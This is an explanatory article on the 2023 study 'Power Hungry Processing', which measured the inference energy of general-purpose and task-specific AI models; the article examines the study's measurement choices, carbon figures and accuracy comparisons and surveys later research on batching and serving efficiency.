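# "Power Hungry Processing": the energy costs of general-purpose and task-specific AI models

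## What did the study measure, and how?

In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell measured the electricity that 88 AI models use to answer requests. They wanted to know how much more energy is used and carbon emitted when a general-purpose model does a task that a model built for that task could do. Luccioni and Jernite worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets, and Strubell worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. They posted the paper on 28 November 2023 and published it in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their main finding was that general-purpose models used more energy on the same tasks, often many times more.

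An AI model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which developers set during training by adjusting them over many examples. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. A single inference takes far less computation than training, but a popular service may perform billions of them a day.

Earlier research had mostly looked at training, including Strubell's own 2019 paper with Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, which estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of what were then large language models. Training is easier to measure because it runs on known machines and has a definite end, while inference is spread across many machines and continues indefinitely. One exception was Luccioni's 2022 study of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which included the energy used by a deployed copy.

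Earlier figures suggested that inference mattered a good deal. Google reported translating more than 100 billion words a day in 2016, which Luccioni and colleagues convert to about a billion queries a day by assuming 100 words per query. They also cite company figures that put inference at 80 to 90% of demand for machine-learning computing in the cloud (Amazon), 60% of machine-learning energy use (Google) and about a third of the machine-learning carbon footprint (Meta). These are shares of different things, and none of them shows how much energy a particular model uses on a particular task.

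Training one general-purpose model can use less energy than training a separate model for each task, which is a common argument for general-purpose models. But if the single model uses more energy per answer, enough answers will cancel the saving.

### The terms

A task-specific model does one thing. Typically, it might take a film review and return one score for "positive" and one for "negative". A general-purpose model takes written instructions and can attempt many tasks. Asked about the same review, it generates the word "positive", choosing from its whole vocabulary. The paper also calls these models "multi-purpose" and "zero-shot", the latter because they get an instruction but no worked examples.

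The review question is a discriminative task, one whose answer is a category or a span of the input. A generative task produces new text or a new image. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 100-watt device that runs for an hour uses 100 watt-hours (Wh). Luccioni and colleagues give their results in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 1,000 inferences, which is the same number as watt-hours per inference. For scale, they put a full smartphone charge at 12 Wh.

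Converting energy use into emissions requires the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, with other greenhouse gases converted to their carbon dioxide equivalents. Carbon intensity depends on the grid, so the same computation on the same chip causes lower emissions when the electricity comes from hydropower than when it comes from coal.

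### Tasks, models and runs

The study covers ten tasks, with three datasets for each.

| Task | What the model does | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | labels a text, such as a review | IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, SST 2 |
| Token classification | labels the words in a text, such as names | ReCoRD, WikiANN, CoNLL 2003 |
| Extractive question answering | picks out the words of a passage that answer a question | SQuAD, SQuAD v2, SciQ |
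| Masked language modelling | fills in a hidden word | BookCorpus, C4, OSCAR |
| Image classification | names what a picture shows | CIFAR 10, CIFAR 100, ImageNet 1K |
| Object detection | finds and labels objects in a picture | Visual Genome, CPPE-5, COCO |
| Text generation | continues a text | WikiText, BookCorpus, OSCAR |
| Summarization | shortens a text | SAMSum, CNN-Daily Mail, XSum |
| Image captioning | describes a picture in words | Visual Genome, RedCaps, COCO |
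| Image generation | makes a picture from a written prompt | DiffusionDB, ImageReward, SD Prompts |

The last four are the generative ones. (The usual count of 30 datasets includes four of them twice.)

For each task, "Power Hungry Processing" tested the eight most downloaded models on Hugging Face, skipping those that were trained on another language or did not fit the datasets. This gave 80 task-specific models. Popularity is a sensible guide to what people run, at least among users of open models in 2023, but it favours small and familiar models. The text-generation group, for example, includes several sizes of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

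The eight general-purpose models came from two families, Flan-T5 and BLOOMz, with four sizes of each. Flan-T5 is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. BLOOMz is decoder-only, meaning a single part does both. The eight models ranged from 222 million parameters (Flan-T5-base) to 11 billion (Flan-T5-xxl).

The researchers tested these eight models on only three tasks: text classification, question answering and summarization. They could find models with a unified architecture for those three tasks but not for all ten, especially not for tasks that mix text and images. The comparison between general-purpose and task-specific models therefore covers only text and excludes image generation, which used the most energy in the study.

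Each run consisted of 1,000 inferences by one model on one dataset, and the authors repeated each run ten times. That comes to about three million inferences across the study. The general-purpose models received the same 1,000 samples as the task-specific models, with a fixed instruction added to each. In the text-generation task, models generated just ten new tokens per input, far fewer than in a typical chatbot answer.

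Luccioni and colleagues ran inputs through the models one at a time. They did not use batching, in which a chip processes several requests together, because requests to deployed models arrive irregularly and can be hard to group. Large commercial services do use batching, which spreads a chip's power draw over more answers.

### What the meter counts

The authors rented their hardware from Amazon Web Services in Oregon and measured its energy use with CodeCarbon, an open-source package that Luccioni helped to write. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the package samples the power drawn by a computer's main parts, every 15 seconds by default, and calculates energy use by multiplying power by time and adding up the results.

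CodeCarbon measures some of the energy use and estimates the rest. For Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI, it reads their built-in sensors. For the central processor, it reads a hardware energy counter where it can, and otherwise looks up the processor's rated power and scales it by how busy the processor is. Memory (RAM) has no usable counter on most machines, so CodeCarbon estimates its power from the amount installed.

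The measurement excludes disks and network traffic. It includes cooling only if the user supplies a multiplier for data-centre overhead, and the default multiplier of one adds nothing. It therefore covers roughly the server, which is more than the active chip but less than the whole building.

An earlier edition of CodeCarbon's *Methodology* describes the default "machine" mode, which counts the energy used by every processor and GPU and all the memory in the computer, whether or not the job uses them. This makes little difference on a machine with one GPU, but the study ran on a machine with several.

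### One GPU or eight

According to the May 2024 text, all the experiments ran on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The October 2024 text instead describes a node of eight A100s, and a footnote adds that the results include the idle power of the GPUs that were not in use. The authors' data did not change with the description. Luccioni, posting as sasha (2023), last updated the public data folder in *CO2_inference* on 9 November 2023, and its history showed nothing newer a year later.

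Counting the idle GPUs can reduce the ratio between a large model's measured energy use and a small one's. Suppose a hypothetical small model draws 100 W for 10 seconds and a large one draws 300 W for 50 seconds. The small model uses 1,000 joules (a joule is one watt for one second) and the large one uses 15,000, or 15 times as much. Seven idle GPUs at 50 W each add 350 W to both. The small model's total is then 450 W for 10 seconds, or 4,500 joules, and the large one's is 650 W for 50 seconds, or 32,500 joules, which is only about 7 times as much.

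Written generally, with *P* for the power that a model itself causes, *t* for its running time and *I* for the constant idle power, the ratio is

(*P*₂ + *I*) × *t*₂ / ((*P*₁ + *I*) × *t*₁)

As *I* grows, the powers matter less and the ratio approaches *t*₂/*t*₁, the ratio of the running times, which is 5 in the example.

Both absolute figures rise, the small model's by a factor of 4.5 and the large model's by a factor of 2.2. The published ratio between two models is right if they drew the same power in the real tests. If the larger models drew more, as one would expect when a small model leaves much of a chip unused, the published ratios understate the difference between the models themselves.

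The study's energy per query includes the power drawn by idle GPUs. This is appropriate for someone who rents a whole eight-GPU server to run one small model, since they do consume that power, but the figure is too high for an operator who keeps all eight chips busy.

Memory may add a second constant of the same sort. On the Hugging Face page for *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), a reader asked whether the figure for one image generator included seven idle GPUs and 1,148 GiB of mostly unused RAM. The thread has no answer. The October text makes clear whether the GPUs were included but not whether the RAM was, and the RAM's contribution could be just as large.

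Version 2 of CodeCarbon assumed that memory draws 3 W for every 8 GB. An October 2023 log on Hugging Face shows that this version was in use at the time, though the version used in the study is unconfirmed. For 1,148 GiB of memory, CodeCarbon would estimate about 430 W without measuring it. Another user's log on Hugging Face, from a server with about 1,008 GB, records 378 W for memory and 481 W for five GPUs.

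CodeCarbon's developers have since dropped the rule, because memory's power draw depends more on the number of modules than on their capacity. The current version would assign about 38 W to a server with a terabyte of memory. If the study's totals include another 430 W, the invented ratio of 15 falls to about 6.

The authors published logs that split the energy between GPU, processor and memory, so a reader could subtract the memory estimate. Separating the working GPU's energy from that of the seven idle ones is harder, because CodeCarbon's standard log combines all eight in a single column.

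In *How do these numbers compare to the findings of Sasha Luccioni`s paper*, a master's student, cisfer, pointed out that the image generator Stable Diffusion XL used 11.41 kWh per 1,000 images in the study but 1.64 kWh in AI Energy Score, a later benchmark that Luccioni also worked on. The project replied that the study had used default settings, which made much bigger images, and that the rest of the difference came from "the hardware and set up". Neither mentioned idle GPUs, which would be part of any such set-up difference.

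### From energy to carbon

The emission figures are also inconsistent. Luccioni and colleagues give the average carbon intensity of Amazon's Oregon region as 297.6 grams per kWh, but dividing the emissions in their tables by the corresponding energy use does not produce that number.

"Power Hungry Processing" reports 14.46 grams of carbon emissions and 0.104 kWh per 1,000 inferences for the largest BLOOMz model, or 139 grams per kWh. The ratio is between 138 and 141 for the other seven general-purpose models, and 139 for the most carbon-intensive image generator (1,594 grams for 11.49 kWh). However, the totals for the whole project, 178.97 kg and 754.66 kWh, imply 237 grams per kWh.

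The paper therefore uses three different carbon intensities, and the one implied by the total is the oddest. Image generation averaged 2.9 kWh per 1,000 images, so its 240 runs used about 700 kWh, nearly all of the project's energy. If the tables' factor of 139 applied to those runs, the remaining tasks used far too little energy to raise the average to 237. The authors must have calculated the total in some other way.

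"Power Hungry Processing" does not explain the conversion. The code for its Hugging Face demo doesn't either, since it reads finished energy and emission values from a file and contains no conversion step.

The mismatch may come from how CodeCarbon chooses a carbon intensity. The package does this automatically, and when it has no figure for the cloud region, it uses one for the state, the country or, finally, the whole world. CodeCarbon warns that its output doesn't record which of these it used, and that Amazon publishes no regional figures. The authors could have taken 297.6 from one source while their software applied 139 from another. This is a guess, but sources for the same place do differ this much. The Green Web Foundation's *cloud regions metadata* lists 94 grams per kWh for Google's Oregon region in 2023.

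A wrong carbon intensity would not affect the energy results, because CodeCarbon calculates energy first and then multiplies it by the carbon intensity. The ratios between models' emissions in grams would also be unaffected if the same carbon intensity was used for all of them, and the near-constant 139 in the tables suggests that it was.

The paper's absolute carbon figures are unreliable. With the stated 297.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, every emission figure in the tables would be about 2.1 times as high. The paper compares generating 1,000 images with its most carbon-intensive model to driving 4.1 miles in an average petrol car, and this distance would become nearly nine miles. It is safer to multiply the kilowatt-hours by the carbon intensity of the relevant grid.

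## How much more energy did the general-purpose models use?

On the same task, the general-purpose models used up to about 33 times as much energy as the task-specific ones, though most of the comparisons that Luccioni and colleagues print come to between 3 and 15 times. The differences between tasks were far larger. These are averages for the task-specific models, eight per task:

| Task | Mean energy per 1,000 inferences (kWh) | Standard deviation |
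|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Extractive question answering | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Text generation (10 new tokens) | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| Summarization | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| Image generation | 2.907 | 3.31 |

Generating an image took about 1,450 times as much energy as classifying a text. The text classification figure, 0.002 kWh per 1,000 texts, has only one significant digit, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1,160 to 1,940. The standard deviation for image generation exceeds the mean because Stable Diffusion XL used 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images, while the other seven models averaged about 1.7. Some of the spread also comes from differences in the size of the images the models generate.

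Generating text took more than ten times as much energy as classifying it, even when answers were only ten tokens long. But object detection, a discriminative task, used 0.038 kWh, nearly as much as text generation.

The type of task explained more of the variation in emissions than the size of the model did. Within each type, larger models tended to emit more, but tiny-sd, a small image generator with about 500 million parameters, emitted 100 g of carbon dioxide per 1,000 images, compared with 0.6 g for models that sort text into categories. Luccioni and colleagues judged this from a plot and did not calculate each factor's share of the variation.

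### The same task with both kinds of model

"Power Hungry Processing" gives most of the direct comparisons in grams of carbon dioxide, and the ratios should be the same for energy. Several of the task-specific models are versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyzes text but does not generate it.

| Task | Task-specific, per 1,000 inferences | General-purpose, per 1,000 inferences | Ratio |
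|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.3 g (most efficient models) | 10 g | 33 |
| Sentiment | 0.32 g (multilingual BERT) | 4.67 g (BLOOMz-7B) | 15 |
| Sentiment | 0.32 g (multilingual BERT) | 2.66 g (Flan-T5-xl) | 8 |
| Question answering | 0.70 g (BERT-large) | 2.36 g (Flan-T5-base) | 3.4 |
| Summarization | 4–10 g | 20–30 g | 2 to 7.5 |

In their abstract, Luccioni and colleagues call general-purpose generative models "orders of magnitude more expensive" than task-specific ones, "even when controlling for the number of model parameters". The published figures do not support this for models doing the same task, because "orders of magnitude" implies a factor of at least 100 and the highest ratio is 33. That ratio uses the most efficient task-specific models, so a comparison of averages would probably give a lower one. The totals include energy used by idle GPUs, which may have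 reduced all these ratios, but the size of this effect can't be calculated from the published tables.

The claim about parameters is harder to defend. Multilingual BERT has about 170 million parameters, Flan-T5-xl has 2.8 billion and BLOOMz-7B has 7 billion, so the sentiment ratios mix the effect of generality with the effect of size. "Power Hungry Processing" discusses models of roughly equal size only for question answering, where it compares BERT-large, with about 340 million parameters, to Flan-T5-base, with 222 million. Flan-T5-base used 3.4 times as much energy despite being smaller, though the paper mistakenly describes this gap as "less than 3 times". BLOOMz-560M, which is somewhat larger than BERT-large, used 3.3 times as much energy as BERT-large.

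The gap for summarization may disappear after accounting for model size. Flan-T5-base averaged 3.67 g across the three tasks. If that average weights the tasks equally, its three figures sum to 11.0 g, and subtracting 2.36 g for question answering leaves at most 8.7 g for summarization. This is within the task-specific range of 4 to 10 g, so the quoted 20 to 30 g can't apply to every general-purpose model. Luccioni and colleagues attribute most of the gap to size, since none of their task-specific summarizers had more than 600 million parameters.

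### Where the extra energy goes

A BERT classifier passes a review through its layers once and produces two scores, *z*₁ for "positive" and *z*₂ for "negative". A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

A general-purpose model applies the same function to a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens for Flan-T5 and 250,000 for BLOOMz. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the gap in classification to this larger number of options.

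The vocabulary can only be part of the reason. In BLOOMz-7B, the weights that score the vocabulary are about 1 billion of the 7.1 billion parameters, so scoring takes at most about a seventh of the arithmetic. In BLOOMz-560M, they are nearly half of the parameters, so scoring could almost double the model's arithmetic. That is not enough to explain a 3.3-fold difference in energy.

Longer answers take much more energy because a language model generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before running again. Writing ten tokens therefore takes ten runs, while filling in one hidden word takes only one. Text generation used about 15 times as much energy as this fill-in task, partly because of the repeated runs and partly because the text-generation group included larger models, such as OPT-6.7b.

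Output length cannot explain the gap in classification, because the general-purpose models generated about one token per answer. Flan-T5 averaged exactly 1.00 token on all three sentiment datasets, and BLOOMz averaged about one on two of them and between 1.5 and 2.6 on IMDB. Flan-T5-xl still emitted eight times as much carbon dioxide as multilingual BERT.

Luccioni and colleagues also write that longer outputs amplify the difference between the two kinds of model. This holds for the difference in grams but not for the ratio. Summaries were the longest outputs, at 8.5 to 13.6 tokens, but summarization has one of the smallest ratios in the study. The paper gives output lengths only for the general-purpose models, so readers can't check whether the task-specific models produced summaries as long.

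General-purpose models also use energy to process an instruction with each input. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) lists this overhead among the reasons for language models' higher energy use. It could matter here because the sentiment inputs were short, averaging 28 to 59 tokens. A ten-token instruction would lengthen a 28-token input by more than a third.

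Size is probably the largest cause of the sentiment gap, but energy use rose much more slowly than parameter count:

| Flan-T5 model | Parameters | kWh per 1,000 | BLOOMz model | Parameters | kWh per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 222 million | 0.026 | 560M | 559 million | 0.054 |
| large | 750 million | 0.055 | 1B | 1.7 billion | 0.062 |
| xl | 2.8 billion | 0.058 | 3B | 3 billion | 0.073 |
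| xxl | 11 billion | 0.083 | 7B | 7 billion | 0.104 |

Flan-T5-xxl has 50 times as many parameters as Flan-T5-base but used only 3.2 times as much energy. Among the BLOOMz models, energy use less than doubled with a 13-fold increase in size. The constant power draw of idle GPUs would reduce the relative differences between models, and so would running one request at a time. Output length also complicates the comparison. Flan-T5-large used twice as much energy as Flan-T5-base, but it also generated 5.4 tokens per SciQ answer, compared with 2.0 for the smaller model.

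At about 3 billion parameters, the sequence-to-sequence Flan-T5 used a fifth less energy than the decoder-only BLOOMz, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 used less than the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMz. The difference came mainly from summarization, while the two families had similar emissions in classification and question answering.

Luccioni and colleagues attribute this to attention, the operation by which a model draws on other parts of the text. When Flan-T5 writes a token, it uses only the final layer of the part that read the input. BLOOMz uses the whole text so far at every layer, so its energy use rises faster as the output gets longer. Another, simpler reason may be that only the part of Flan-T5 that writes the output, roughly half of its parameters, runs for each new token, whereas all of BLOOMz runs.

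### What the extra energy bought

Using less energy is no advantage if the answers are much worse, so "Power Hungry Processing" also scores the answers of all eight general-purpose models and the 24 task-specific models for the same three tasks. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, and ROUGE does something similar for summaries.

| Dataset and score | Task-specific | Flan-T5 | BLOOMz |
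|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 0.75–0.99 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.92–0.95 |
| IMDB (accuracy) | 0.71–0.93 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (accuracy) | 0.73–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.85–0.95 |
| SciQ (accuracy) | 0.44–0.48 | 0.53–0.72 | 0.92–0.97 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 0.87–0.98 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.43–0.54 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1, answerable questions) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.21–0.27 |
| SAMSum (ROUGE) | 0.12–0.33 | 0.30–0.49 | 0.23–0.32 |
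| XSum (ROUGE) | 0.16–0.45 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.15–0.21 |
| CNN-Daily Mail (ROUGE) | 0.22–0.44 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.09–0.21 |

The general-purpose models were better at classifying sentiment on average, scoring 0.94 on SST-2 against 0.85 for the task-specific models. Multilingual BERT, the low-energy model in the 8-fold and 15-fold comparisons, scored only 0.75, while Flan-T5-xl scored 0.96, so those ratios compare the energy use of a mediocre classifier with that of a good one.

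Task-specific models can also classify sentiment well. A version of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, scored 0.99 on SST-2, and a RoBERTa-large classifier scored 0.92 on all three sentiment datasets. The eight classifiers averaged 0.002 kWh with a standard deviation of 0.001, so either of these two is unlikely to have used close to the 0.019 kWh implied by Flan-T5-xl's 2.66 g. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) also found fine-tuned classifiers at least as accurate as prompted language models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

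The general-purpose models also had more relevant training than the term "zero-shot" suggests. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang, Sutawika and colleagues (2022) made BLOOMz by fine-tuning BLOOM on an extended version of the task collection used for an earlier model, T0. The T0 collection included IMDB and XSum, according to *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022), and Rotten Tomatoes, according to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), so BLOOMz had probably trained on examples from these datasets. Several of the task-specific sentiment models had trained on tweets or product reviews instead of film reviews.

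BLOOMz appears to have had an easier task on SciQ. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, released the dataset in two versions. One gives a question and four options, and the other gives a question and a passage in which the model must find the answer. They left the passage out of the multiple-choice version because it would make the questions trivial.

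The task-specific models in the study can only pick words out of a passage. Luccioni and colleagues scored the general-purpose models with a different tool, the LM Evaluation Harness, which treats SciQ as multiple choice. A template in the harness's *Your First Task* supplies the passage and the four options together, a combination that Welbl and his co-authors avoided. If the study used that format, BLOOMz's scores of 0.92 to 0.97 are not comparable with the task-specific models' 0.44 to 0.48. The format would not explain why Flan-T5 scored only 0.53 to 0.72.

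The SQuAD v2 scores, by contrast, look too low. SQuAD v2 adds unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD, and they make up about half of its development set. For all eight general-purpose models, the SQuAD v2 score is almost exactly half the SQuAD score, falling from 0.98 to 0.49 for Flan-T5-xxl and from 0.54 to 0.27 for BLOOMz-7B. The calculation most likely counted each unanswerable question as a zero, although the column is supposed to cover only questions with answers. Doubling the scores would put Flan-T5 ahead of the task-specific models but leave BLOOMz well behind.

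Narrow summarization models can lose about half their score on a kind of summary they weren't trained to write. A DistilBART model fine-tuned on XSum scored 0.45 on XSum but 0.23 on CNN-Daily Mail. Another, fine-tuned on CNN-Daily Mail, scored 0.44 there but 0.21 on XSum. The general-purpose Flan-T5 beat most of the task-specific models on XSum and SAMSum, and three of its four sizes beat all of them on SAMSum.

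Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model are hard to score on the same scale, and that the general-purpose models' results depend on the wording of the instruction. The energy measurements are more reliable than the accuracy comparison. Together they support using a small model where a good one exists for the exact task, but they do not show how much energy greater accuracy requires in general.

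### When does use overtake training?

The study also estimated how many inferences it takes for a model's use to consume as much energy as its training. For BLOOMz-7B, the original training took 51,686 kWh and fine-tuning took 7,571 kWh. At 0.0001 kWh per inference, the number is

(51,686 + 7,571) / 0.0001 ≈ 593 million

BLOOMz-560M would need to answer about 205 million queries to use as much energy as its training did. "Power Hungry Processing" cites an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 10 million users a day at its peak. If that many users each made one query a day, BLOOMz-7B would reach parity in about 59 days. The paper suggests that the energy used by ChatGPT's queries would overtake that of its training within "a few weeks or months", but this is an illustration, since neither figure for ChatGPT was public.

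The training total is incomplete. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final training run of the 176-billion-parameter model caused only about 37% of the project's computing emissions. The rest included trial runs and evaluation. If the same share applied to the energy used for the 7-billion-parameter version, training would total about 140,000 kWh, and parity would take nearly 1.5 billion inferences. Development has also become more energy-intensive. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) puts the full development of the Olmo 3 family at about 12.3 million kWh, some 200 times the BLOOMz-7B total, though that covers several models.

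The energy per inference is just as uncertain, because it depends on how a service groups requests. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) estimates that a later model, OLMo 2 7B, reaches parity with training after 1.05 billion inferences if requests arrive at one per second. For the same trained model, the estimate rises to 20.9 billion if all the requests arrive at once and the chip can process them in large batches.

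Whether replacing a general-purpose model with a task-specific one saves energy depends on the energy saved per query and the energy needed to train the replacement, so the parity figure is of little help in deciding. On sentiment, multilingual BERT saved 4.35 g of emissions per 1,000 queries compared with BLOOMz-7B, or about 0.031 kWh at the conversion factor in the study's tables. If fine-tuning an existing small model took 1 kWh, the savings would offset that after about 32,000 queries. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but someone with a few hundred reviews to label would save energy by using an existing general-purpose model.

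### The authors' conclusion

Luccioni and colleagues consider the gap on discriminative tasks their most compelling result, because companies were replacing small models with general-purpose ones when the paper was written. Google and Bing had used BERT-style models in search since 2019, and in 2023 both began adding large generative models. Luccioni and colleagues accept that doing many tasks with one model is useful. But for well-defined tasks, among which they count web search and navigation, they "do not see convincing evidence for the necessity of" deploying general-purpose models.

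"Power Hungry Processing" provides only indirect evidence about search. It uses extractive question answering as a stand-in, for which the relevant comparison is the 3.4-fold difference between BERT-large and Flan-T5-base. A search engine that writes an answer from several pages also performs a different task from one that highlights a sentence. The study could not measure the commercial systems, whose operators had not disclosed their models' energy use or, in most cases, their size.

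"Power Hungry Processing" describes its results as initial data points that do not represent every way of deploying a model. It leaves for later work the effects of other hardware, lower numerical precision and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

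## Does the finding hold for newer models and real services?

The finding holds for sorting short texts into categories. In a German test, language models from 2024 and early 2025 used at least 45 times as much energy as the most accurate small classifier. Commercial services are harder to judge, because they run their models much more efficiently than Luccioni and colleagues did in 2023. In long jobs with many steps, a larger model can use less energy than a smaller one because it fails less often.

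### Sorting comments on nuclear waste

The German test appears in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, by Johannes Zschache and Tilman Hartwig of the German Environment Agency. Public bodies sometimes have to pass large numbers of objections to the right departments. Zschache and Hartwig took 378 public comments on Germany's search for a nuclear-waste repository, sorted under 14 topics. They trained small classifiers on half of the comments and tested them on the other 189, repeating this with ten different splits. They gave the language models only an instruction and the list of topics, without any examples.

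| Model | Energy for 189 comments (Wh) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, character sequences | under 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Linear classifier, word counts | under 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Linear classifier, sentence embeddings | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), sentence embeddings | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.58 | 0.45 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 5.74 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.86 | 0.35 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 11.00 | 0.40 |
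| Jamba Mini 1.5 | 17.42 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.66 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 79.64 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 14B | 155.20 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 32B | 373.56 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 70B | 702.06 | 0.46 |

The best classifier used a model with 278 million parameters to turn each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A simple linear formula then used the embedding to choose a topic. Qwen 2.5 72B, the most accurate language model, used about 400 times as much energy and scored lower. Even the linear classifier that only counted two- and three-character sequences beat six of the eleven language models.

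Zschache and Hartwig write that Qwen 2.5 7B used a seventh of the energy of the 72-billion-parameter version, and that its accuracy was 0.07 lower. In their table, the figures are closer to a ninth of the energy and 0.06 lower accuracy. The two Llama-based DeepSeek models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, used about 14 times as much energy as the ordinary Llama models of the same size, with almost no change in accuracy.

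Zschache and Hartwig acknowledge that they compared classifiers trained for the task with language models that were not. Fine-tuning the language models, or putting a few examples in the prompt, might have narrowed the accuracy gap. They also left out the energy used to train the classifiers. The lowest energy figures are rough because the fastest classifiers finished in a hundredth of a second, while CodeCarbon took a reading only every 15 seconds.

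The accuracy results were different on four public datasets, where the classifiers had 200 training examples each:

| Dataset | Best small classifier | Best language model | Language model's energy for 200 texts (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.83 | 0.88 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 34.15 |
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 0.43 | 0.68 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 38.20 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 0.79 | 0.91 (Jamba Mini 1.5, tied with two others) | 8.37 |
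| Emotions | 0.59 | 0.61 (DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 70B) | 670.40 |

The small classifiers in this table used 0.04 Wh or less. Zschache and Hartwig suspect that the language models had been trained on some of these public datasets, which is less likely for the German comments. The classifiers may also have had too few training examples. In the 2023 study, a RoBERTa-large classifier scored 0.92 on Rotten Tomatoes, about the same as the best language models here. The large gap on Yelp is harder to dismiss, and someone with only 200 labelled reviews might reasonably accept the extra energy use.

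### How commercial services run their models

Large commercial services process requests in batches, which Luccioni and colleagues did not do. Batching spreads a chip's power draw over more answers. It also reduces memory reads, because a chip has to read the model's parameters to write a token, and one reading can serve every request in the batch.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. They found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Memory limits batch size because each unfinished answer takes up space that grows with its length. On one B200, Qwen 3 32B could handle up to 512 ordinary conversations at once but only 128 reasoning problems. Each reasoning token took about twice as much energy, and the answers were 11 times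 as long, so a reasoning answer used 23 times as much energy as a conversational one.

Running requests one at a time can use even more extra energy. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested seven configurations on a server with eight H100s. The configurations used an average of 6.6 times as much energy per token when handling one request at a time as they did under full load, and individual results ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 times.

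Better software also reduces energy use. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), including Luccioni and Strubell, cut it by up to 73% compared with an unoptimized setup. Much of the improvement came from vLLM, a program that uses memory more efficiently and can replace each finished request in a batch with a new one. Some techniques help only when a chip is lightly loaded. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This used up to 29% less energy at small batch sizes but 26% more at a batch size of 128.

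Newer chips usually use less energy, but not always. At matched speed limits, the B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 88% of Chung and colleagues' language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. In Zschache and Hartwig's test, however, Llama 3.1 8B used 5.86 Wh on an H100 and 2.88 Wh on a V100, a chip two generations older. The model took about a fifth of a second per comment on the H100, which suggests that it processed the comments one at a time and left most of the larger chip unused.

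The effect of lower numerical precision on energy use depends on load in the same way. In Yang and Armour's fully loaded tests, storing each of a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced energy use by about a quarter and barely changed benchmark scores. But Chung and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, partly because converting between number formats takes extra work.

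These savings overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. Still, the 2023 study's absolute figures for generating text are probably several times too high for a busy service today.

### Does batching narrow the gap between small and large models?

The serving experiments above used generative models, so they don't directly compare a batched classifier with a batched language model. The likely effect of batching on that comparison depends on how busy the small model is.

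If both models receive enough requests to fill batches, batching probably widens the energy gap between them. Without batching, fixed power probably makes up much of a small classifier's measured energy. With full batches, energy use depends more on the amount of arithmetic, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. BLOOMz-7B has about 42 times as many parameters as multilingual BERT but used only 15 times as much energy on sentiment analysis in 2023. Full batches could move that energy ratio towards 40.

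The gap could disappear if the small model gets little traffic. A general-purpose service can fill its batches with requests for many tasks, while one company's review classifier may receive only one request per second. The training-parity estimates for OLMo 2 7B imply that it uses about 20 times as much energy per query at that rate as in large batches. An increase that large in the small model's energy use alone would cancel a 15-fold advantage. Running the classifier on an ordinary processor, or several classifiers on one GPU, would avoid much of the increase.

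### Energy per answer in 2026

In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of energy per task and converted them to a common measurement boundary that covers the server and the building's overhead, such as cooling, but not idle machines or the manufacture of the hardware. To convert them, Bahi multiplied figures for the AI chips alone by 1.72 and figures for the server by 1.13.

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
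|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.0023 | 0.0011–0.0034 |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One generated image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
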